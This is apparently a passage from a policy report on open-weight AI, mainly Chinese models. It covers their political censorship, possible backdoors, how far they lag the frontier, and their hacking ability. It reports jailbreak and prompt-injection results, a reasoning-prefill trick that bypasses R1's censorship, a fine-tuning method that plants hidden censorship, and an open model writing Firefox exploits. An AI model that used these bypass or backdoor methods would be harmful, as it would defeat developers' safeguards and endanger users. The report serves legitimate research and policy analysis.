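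The case for withholding a model's weights holds only if the model gives attackers a serious ability that they can't already get from another open model, and tests can detect this before release. The provider's controls must also make a closed service much harder to misuse than a downloaded copy, or withholding the weights will do little to prevent misuse.

The case for withholding depends equally on other developers, who must either hold back too or be far enough behind for defenders to make real progress. Defenders must use that time to install fixes as well as find flaws, and people who need the model for defence or research must be able to get access quickly. Finally, withholding must prevent more harm than it causes by leaving the model under the control of a few companies.

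If other developers are only a few months behind, permanently withholding the weights achieves little more than withholding them for those few months. A long delay would need the cooperation of every laboratory able to build a similar model, including those in China.

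## The case that a model's Chinese origin matters

The arguments about marginal risk and irreversible release apply to any open-weight model, whoever made it. Some critics also object to DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM because their developers answer to the Chinese government. They make four claims: that Chinese developers train political censorship into the weights, that they could plant hidden behaviour in them, that foreign users will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, and that China gains influence if its models become the default choice. Researchers have measured the censorship many times, but nobody has found the hidden behaviour. Whether the other two claims hold depends a lot on how people run the models.

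### Political censorship

Chinese law requires AI companies to censor content. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that companies must pass a security assessment before launching a service that could sway public opinion, and that officials check how the models answer political questions.

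Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general differences in training or technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models and was the only one based on a version that predates the 2023 rules. That fits the idea that the rules cause the censorship, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it.

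Some refusals come from the model itself, and others come from a filter on the company's own service, which doesn't affect people who download the weights. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company accounts on the service run by its maker, Moonshot, but answered all 20 through another host. Eight of the questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Another six were about Nintendo, and there was no apparent political reason to refuse them. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash had no such block, yet it complied with only 18% of the prompts critical of China, compared with 96% of harmless political prompts.

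The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the best-known government test in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so the company's filters can't have affected the results, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). On one set of questions, V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Overall, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

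An English-speaking user of V3.1 would have seen roughly a rise from 2% or 3% to 5%, which sounds less serious than "four times as many". CAISI found a similar split between languages when it tested another Chinese model that November. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the question set, so these scores are not comparable with those from September. The split between languages is what one would expect if developers censor mainly to satisfy rules for services inside China.

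Most of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation dealt with nonpolitical questions such as performance and security. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These faults are serious, but they seem to result from weak safety training, and a company in any country could neglect its safety training or improve it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but the evaluation covered only one foreign company's models.

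### What the downloaded weights contain

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied the published weights of two Qwen3 models. They used GPT-5.2 to write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, had Qwen3-32B answer each five times, and kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on ten of these and ran the main test on the other 90, which together covered more than 1,500 established facts. They collected ten answers to each question, and another model checked which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted.

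The researchers chose questions that Qwen3 got wrong, so their results don't show how often it gives misleading answers in general. But it sometimes answers the same question correctly, which shows that a lack of knowledge isn't the cause. When asked in the usual chat format how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always protected them. When the researchers dropped that format and had it continue a text in the voice of an "Unbiased AI", it described restrictions on the Uyghur language.

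DeepSeek's R1 was more heavily censored. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) drew up 96 sensitive subjects, largely from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had deleted, and asked R1 30 questions on each. On 66 of the subjects, R1 answered every question with a refusal or a stock statement in praise of China. This rate is far above CAISI's 5% and 12%, partly because Naseh and colleagues counted every stock answer on subjects they had picked for their sensitivity, while CAISI counted agreement with misleading claims.

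They also report that the censorship persists when people run R1 privately. But China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) describes early reports that R1 would discuss Tiananmen and Taiwan once it ran on a normal computer. The people behind those reports were probably running one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, because R1 itself has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a normal computer. Naseh and colleagues tested all six on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and none censored more than 0.3% of them.

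Users can remove most of the open refusals. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but skips this step when it censors. Naseh and colleagues started the reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and got full answers to 98% of the censored prompts. The company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and its version refused none of them. The retraining may have made the answers less accurate, though. GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers and judged the original R1's more accurate 58% of the time. In one case, Perplexity's version wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989.

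A slant in what the model mentions is harder to remove, because the user may not notice it. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of what the Party calls guidance of public opinion. Their study, funded by a Swedish defence agency, was qualitative, so it shows that the slant exists but not how common it is.

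Evidence is mixed on whether models trained on a Chinese model's output inherit its slant. China Media Project found official claims about Taiwan in a model that the Californian company Bespoke Labs had trained on R1's output. In July 2026 the American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared 152 pairs of prompts, and found that the new model had not inherited the censorship, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese ones.

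American models have political leanings too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 public figures and found clear differences in values even among the American ones. But an American company can change its model's leanings if customers complain, whereas a Chinese company that offers a service in China has to satisfy the censors. That requirement matters a great deal for a chatbot that teaches history but hardly at all for one that writes code.

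### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For instance, a coding model might write insecure code whenever it sees the name of a certain company. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute and its DigiChina project, found "no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors" in advanced AI systems. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that there was still no solid evidence to support American officials' fear of such backdoors in Chinese models. Researchers have, however, found the models' well-known censorship in their weights.

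Planting a behaviour is easy, however. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The new model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, so a customer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the censorship. It got 81% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 85% for a model trained without the 30 examples, and scored slightly higher than that model on a set of hard science questions.

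This planted behaviour had no trigger, so anyone who asked about Taiwan would have found it. It also spread to other sensitive subjects and made the model skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions, which might have revealed it. Other researchers have trained models to conceal information or pursue hidden goals, but Casademunt and colleagues warn that behaviour implanted in an experiment may be easier to detect than real cases.

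Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. If a trigger appears once in a billion ordinary prompts, a tester who runs a million has about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. Testers also can't read the weights the way a programmer reads code, because the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers.

Tools for looking inside models are improving. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that splits models' internal activity into features, each of which responds to some kind of content, and finds the features that two models don't share. It found a "Chinese government alignment feature" in both R1 and Qwen3. In Qwen3 this was feature number 114,563, which suggests how many features a person might have to sort through. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses Chinese political censorship to test probes, which are small programs that look for signs of deception in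 a model's internal activity. Casademunt and colleagues found a simpler method, asking the censored model whether its own answer was false. The censored model judged this almost as well as an uncensored model did.

But the subjects that Chinese models censor were already well known, so the researchers knew what to ask and could recognise the feature. They would have neither advantage with an unknown backdoor, and finding one suspicious feature doesn't show that there are no others. No method Casademunt and colleagues tried removed all the false answers about well-known subjects, so retraining can't be relied on to remove a behaviour nobody has identified.

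The worry applies to any developer one doesn't trust, and outsiders can inspect a closed American model even less. Users can limit the damage by restricting what a model can access. A file of weights can't open a network connection by itself, so a chatbot on an isolated machine can't leak anything. An agent that reads email and runs code can, so running it on one's own servers is much less reassuring.

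### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Foreign users depend on Chinese suppliers to very different degrees. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, people who use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own apps and services put their data under those companies' control, and the data may be sent to China, where the government might get access to it. Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa, so a customer there may rely on a Chinese company for the computers as well as the model. Running the weights locally or through a trusted host removes most of the data risk.

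Having the weights also protects the user if the supplier withdraws. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Singapore could keep using and retraining its copy under Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence.

Such a user could well lose access to the next version, because Beijing has not settled its policy. Singer and Sheehan (*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025) describe a cycle since 2017 in which the leadership's priority has moved between control and growth. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and Webster (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Cheung and Wang (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026) expect basic models to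 stay free, frontier models to face a security review, and the most sensitive ones to remain inside China.

A user cut off in this way would have an ageing model and need a new base model. Switching is easier than for most infrastructure because the same tools run many open models, but the user would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing. The dependence is real, but it builds up slowly and gives the supplier little immediate leverage. It would become more serious if nobody outside China published models of similar quality.

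### Influence through the default

The argument about influence is mostly about American leadership, not harm to users. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that the U.S. strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says the Chinese models offer roughly 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost, and argues that the race is also about who uses the models.

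The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which cheap models attract developers, whose work improves the models and attracts more developers. By March 2026, people had published over 100,000 models derived from Qwen, and some Chinese design and training methods had become industry standards.

Meta's experience suggests that this kind of influence doesn't last long by itself. Alibaba and 01.AI adopted Llama's design in 2023, but this gave Meta no control over either company, and Qwen overtook Llama in downloads within about two years. China might do better if customers also adopt its chips and cloud services, which are harder to replace than a model file. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly say that outcomes depend on who controls the hardware and software around a model, which is hard to judge from download counts.

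It's also easy to overstate how much of this the Chinese government planned. Meinhardt and colleagues write that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that the labs also publish weights to win customers and credibility. The government has taken advantage of the result by presenting open models as fair access to AI for poorer countries, in contrast to American export controls. If the models also repeat its positions on Taiwan or human rights, wide use could spread those positions, but researchers have studied the models' answers much more than their effect on people's opinions.

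### How this looks from other countries

A government in Asia, Africa or Europe that uses a closed American service also depends on a foreign supplier. That supplier sees the data, sets the rules and can cut off access, as OpenAI did to users in China in July 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues expect that good-enough Chinese open models may reduce the world's reliance on American companies.

India has banned many Chinese apps over data security, but soon after R1 came out it said it would allow DeepSeek on Indian servers, according to China Media Project. Local hosting makes sense if the main danger is where the data goes, but it doesn't change the model's slant. CEPA lists a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages among the products built on Qwen. In a 2025 survey of 292 European AI users cited by Colville and colleagues, 87% were willing to use Chinese models.

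Chinese models appeal to other countries partly because of language. Singapore's digital minister has said that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Southeast Asia. But a country that can adapt a model to its own languages can also add its own censorship. Colville and colleagues report cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote a narrower idea of those rights. Users of those models have more to fear from the local changes than from anything Alibaba or DeepSeek put in the weights.

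## How far behind the frontier the models were, and are

Withholding a dangerous model's weights gives defenders time only until another developer publishes a similar model. In 2022, that delay would have been about two years for a model like GPT-3. Estimates for 2026 range from six weeks to ten months because analysts use different tests and different rules for when one model has caught up with another.

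### How to calculate a lag

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model with score *s* on date *D*, and the first closed model to score at least *s* came out on date *T*(*s*). Then

lag = *D* − *T*(*s*).

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to open models on one popular index. The rule is simple, but frontier scores rise in jumps, so a tiny difference in *s* can change the answer a lot.

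GLM-130B's lag depends on how literally the rule is read. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and GLM-130B matched its MMLU score in August 2022, a lag of 26 months. (Meta's OPT-175B, about as good as GPT-3 on most other tests, had taken 23.) But GLM-130B scored 44.8% to GPT-3's 43.9%, so on a literal reading GPT-3 doesn't count, because it never reached 44.8%. The first general language model clearly above that level was Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021 and which scored 60%. Measured from Gopher, the lag drops to eight months because of a 0.9-point difference that could easily be chance.

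The 26-month figure is the better guide to how long an ability stays unavailable to the public. The eight-month figure measures how far GLM-130B was behind published work. But DeepMind had trained Gopher by the end of 2020, so GLM-130B was about 20 months behind what the best laboratory had privately.

The frontier had also moved well beyond GPT-3 by then. DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM both scored between 67% and 70% on MMLU in spring 2022, more than 40 points above the 25% expected from guessing. GLM-130B scored about 20 points above that baseline. The first Chinese open model to overtake Chinchilla and PaLM was apparently Yi-34B, which came out 19 months after PaLM.

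The lag also grows each day until someone publishes a better open model. A lag calculated on release day is therefore the lowest in that release cycle, and an average over several months will be higher.

### Late 2023: level with GPT-3.5, behind GPT-4

01.AI's Yi-34B, released in November 2023, scored well above GPT-3.5 on MMLU, 11 months after OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT. Alibaba's Qwen-72B scored slightly higher at the end of the month. Neither matched GPT-4, which was by then eight and a half months old, and Chinese open-weight models still trailed it at the end of the year.

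The 11 months depend on a single test that suited Yi-34B. Epoch AI uses a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests. It assumes that a model of ability θ will score about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − δ)))

on a test of difficulty δ, where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so it can compare models that never took the same tests.

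On this index Yi-34B scored 117.4 (uncertainty range 114.5 to 121.4), about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 119.6 in an earlier version. GPT-4 scored 126, and DeepSeek-V2, an open Chinese model, scored 125. Epoch AI treats a difference that small as a tie, so it counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found a much longer lag for GPT-3.5. On four tests covering general knowledge, word problems and short programs, no open model in the study beat GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release rather than 11. The study covered a selection of well-known models, so a less famous one might have beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner, but Yi-34B's poor programming scores suggest that it wouldn't have done well on these tests.

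### Three months, four months and seven

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had varied a lot and closed once, when Llama 3.1 405B matched the score of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-mini reopened it in September 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the average lag since January was four months. This is little evidence that the gap was widening, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method. In October it measured the horizontal distance between the open and closed curves on a chart. In May it found the best open model available on each day, then looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

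The "not significantly better" standard is generous. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled test scores, and counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6. When it was released on 20 April 2026, that put it ahead of GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, and behind Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. Its lag under the stricter standard was five months. But its range of uncertainty, 148 to 159, includes the scores of several newer models, and the generous standard may count it as level with some of them.

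The average gap in 2026 was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress, close to the stricter six-month estimate.

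Yi-34B was 8.6 points behind GPT-4 in November 2023. At the older pace of 6 points a year, that was about 17 months of progress. So the best Chinese open models may be no closer to the frontier in ability than they were in 2023. They are fewer months behind mainly because frontier models now improve faster.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. That average, which includes closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max, is longer than the three-month lag for open models largely because the best open models of 2023 and 2024 were often American, such as Llama 3.1 405B. The strongest open models are now Chinese, so the two lags should be similar if Epoch AI calculates them in the same way.

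### GLM-5.2: one model, six lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and more independent groups have tested it than have tested most open models. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Other measures of the lag ranged from just over three months to almost seven.

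| Measure | Who tested or calculated | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| 70 short hacking tasks | AISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Combined hacking tests | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Combined tests in all subjects | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Four tests of work with tools | Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
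| Simulated company network | AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

CAISI's scores for individual tests vary even more. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, in the 8-bit version that Z.ai seems to offer customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its set-up. It also switched off the closed models' filters, which would otherwise have blocked some answers. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced ten weeks earlier.

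| Test | Task | Public test? | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.2 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Yes | 74.5 | 83.0 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 | 2.8 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 65.6 | 2.9 |
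| ExploitBench | Attacking part of the Chrome browser | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 80.1 | 5.6 |

The odds in the last column are the share a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. On PortBench these are 41.7/58.3, or 0.72, for GLM-5.2 and 80.1/19.9, or 4.0, for Mythos Preview, which is 5.6 times as high. CAISI combines its test results using a formula like Epoch AI's, but with the same slope for every test. If that formula were exactly right, the ratio of two models' odds would be the same on every test. It ranges from 1.2 to 5.6, and the margins of error are too small to explain the difference between GPQA Diamond and PortBench. A single figure for overall ability, or a lag calculated from it, therefore doesn't show how much the gap varies from test to test.

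GLM-5.2's near tie on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence of how far behind it is, because the test has become too easy to separate these models. All five that CAISI compared scored between 90% and 96%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4%, and on PortBench it was about as far behind as GLM-5.2 was.

PortBench, which CAISI hasn't published, is harder. The model must rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language, and is scored on the share of hidden checks the new version passes. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On CAISI's own software test, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, and on PortBench, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, 19 points higher than GLM-5.2.

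### Public tests, private tests and the choice of subject

A model can do well on a public test for reasons that don't carry over to other work. The questions, or close copies of them, may have ended up in its training text, a problem researchers call contamination. The developer can also deliberately train the model on tasks that resemble the test, which Cloutier and colleagues point out is easy to do when the test is public.

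One analysis from 2026 tried to measure the effect by comparing nine public tests with eight private ones. For each test, it recorded when the first closed model and the first open model passed 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, passed several marks in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By mid-2026, the lag was 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

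Contamination may not explain all of that difference. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company, so they often have other firms host the open models, and these firms sometimes run them badly. Some private tests were also less private for American developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that access might have helped its models reach each mark sooner. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look longer than it was.

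CAISI's results also suggest that secrecy is only part of the explanation. ExploitBench is public, yet GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by almost as much on it as on PortBench. Both benchmarks require long stretches of work in which an early mistake can ruin the result. Interconnects reports that open models are far behind on a few unfamiliar kinds of test, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many others. Users notice the same thing, for instance when a long session goes wrong and they have to restart it. In Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months.

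Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These counts depend heavily on the choice of tests. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work with tools, and none tested hacking, biology or work with very long texts.

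The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 then calculated the lag on two general indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, partly because of weak results in advanced mathematics. The Epoch figure is probably the better guide to general ability, though scaling01 had to estimate Kimi K3's score from incomplete results. The Artificial Analysis figure may be closer to what a company would notice in everyday use.

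A single match on release day can also mislead. If an open model matched a closed one released two months earlier, that wouldn't show that the lag had halved from Epoch AI's four-month average, because the two-month figure would describe only one pair of models near the low point of the cycle.

### Hacking

AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking a weak cipher or working out what compiled code does. AISI rates 18 as suitable for technically minded people with little security training, 25 for people with one to three years of experience, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for experts. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

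At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

For the second kind of test, AISI builds simulated computer networks. The main one imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the frontier even then.

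AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so a model that reaches step 11 in the simulation might not get nearly as far on a real company's network. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is.

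The comparisons also don't account for price. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker with a fixed budget could give GLM-5.2 more attempts, so the lag may be shorter at equal cost than at equal token counts.

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of Epoch AI's index that measures hacking. That would put it level with the best closed models of around February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

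But in Anthropic's test of building working exploits, GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos Preview. The results Fasano and colleagues reported work out to success rates of 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this task the lag was only about four months, measured between the two announcements. Both results can be right, since an index of many hacking tests covers more than building exploits.

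Z.ai's figures are even more favorable. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both models on ExploitBench. Z.ai presumably had access only to the public versions of the American models, whose safeguards may have blocked some of the tasks. CAISI avoided that problem by turning the filters off.

Attackers don't always need the best model. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before most users get the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such corrections and asked it to work out how to attack the versions people were still using. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the cost was about $1,000 per release and that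 Firefox has more than 200 million users. An open model that can do this endangers people who update late, even if closed models are far ahead of it.

### Models that nobody outside can use

All these lags are measured from the date a closed model was released or announced, but its developer may have had it much longer. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Measured from the end of training, DeepSeek-V2 took about 21 months to catch up with GPT-4, instead of 14.

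The delay for Mythos Preview was shorter. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. If that was the same version as the one announced, GLM-5.3 matched its exploit-building about five and a half months after Anthropic had it, rather than the four months counted from the announcement. Chinese developers also have private models, but Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks after announcing it.

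Epoch AI's general index also leaves out any model without enough public test results. In May 2026 that excluded Mythos Preview, so the best closed model on the index wasn't the best that existed. This doesn't affect the calculation for an open model that hadn't reached Mythos Preview's level, but it understates the gap in points.

Which date to use depends on the question. The April date is right for defenders in Project Glasswing, who could start work only when Anthropic gave them access to Mythos Preview. For measuring how far Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, the right dates are when each side's models finished training, which outsiders seldom know.

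### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then the others work out how and catch up. They divide the years since 2022 into three eras, each begun by a closed model, and measure how long open models took to match that model.

In the first era, open-weight models took about 17 months to catch up, counting from OpenAI's launch of GPT-3.5 Turbo for developers in March 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B. In the second, DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match o1-preview with an updated version of R1. In the third, which they date from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 caught up in 4.8 months. They conclude that each era's catch-up takes half as long as the one before.

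Three eras are very few to build a trend on, and the choice of starting model affects the result. GPT-5.2 was better than Opus 4.5 on the tests they used for the third era, and open models took six months to match it. Using that figure, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the second era to the third. They also chose different tests for each era, which is sensible because old tests become too easy, but it means the three figures don't measure quite the same thing. Their own staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

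AISI's results are better evidence that the gap has narrowed, at least in hacking, because the same institute tested both older and newer models. On its short tasks, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, while GLM-5.2 lagged by 4 months and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5. But AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 has since matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit test, which suggests that open models didn't take long to catch up in that one skill.

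In the analysis of 17 public and private tests, however, the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both the public and the private ones. In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index and estimated that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose scores were rising faster, might reach it by the end of December 2026 if they kept up that pace. Interconnects also says that closed laboratories could pull clearly ahead in training models continuously on feedback from their users.

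In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The three views imply different dates for an open model to match it. If the record marks the start of a new era and catch-up times halve, that should happen by about the end of January 2027. If the lag stays at six or seven months, it should happen in May or June. If Chinese models need 11 months, as scaling01 projected for Mythos Preview, it should happen in October.

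One early match wouldn't show that the gap is closing, though. Llama 3.1 405B matched the frontier in the summer of 2024, and o1 moved the frontier ahead again within two months. If the gap is closing, the lag should reach a lower peak after each jump instead of returning to about the same one, and it would take at least two or three more jumps to see that.

The measurements would also have to be more consistent. Someone would need to test every major open and closed model soon after its release, using one large set of unpublished tests that no model can yet solve completely, and report the lag day by day under a fixed rule. Either CAISI or AISI could do most of this, since both already have unpublished tests and early access to some closed models. Companies would still need to disclose when they finished training each model, because the lag can appear to shrink just because American developers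 are waiting longer to release their models.

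## Who can run, adapt and build models once weights are public

Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so anyone can soon download a model about as good as today's best closed ones. How people can use it depends on their hardware, data and staff. Supporters of open weights often say that publication lets more people build AI. "Build" can mean running a published model, adapting it or training a new one, and the cost ranges from a few dollars to billions.

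### Running a model

Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model, because the computer has to hold all the weights. The table compares the sizes of GLM-130B, ChatGLM-6B and some later models. The sizes for GLM-130B and GLM-5.3 come from the published files. The others are estimates based on two bytes or half a byte per weight.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at about 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
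|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | Aug. 2022 | 130 billion | 260 GB | 70 GB | Four RTX 3090 gaming cards |
| ChatGLM-6B | Mar. 2023 | 6.2 billion | 12 GB | 3 GB (6 GB to run) | One ordinary gaming card |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | July 2025 | 31 billion | 62 GB | 16 GB | One RTX 5090 gaming card |
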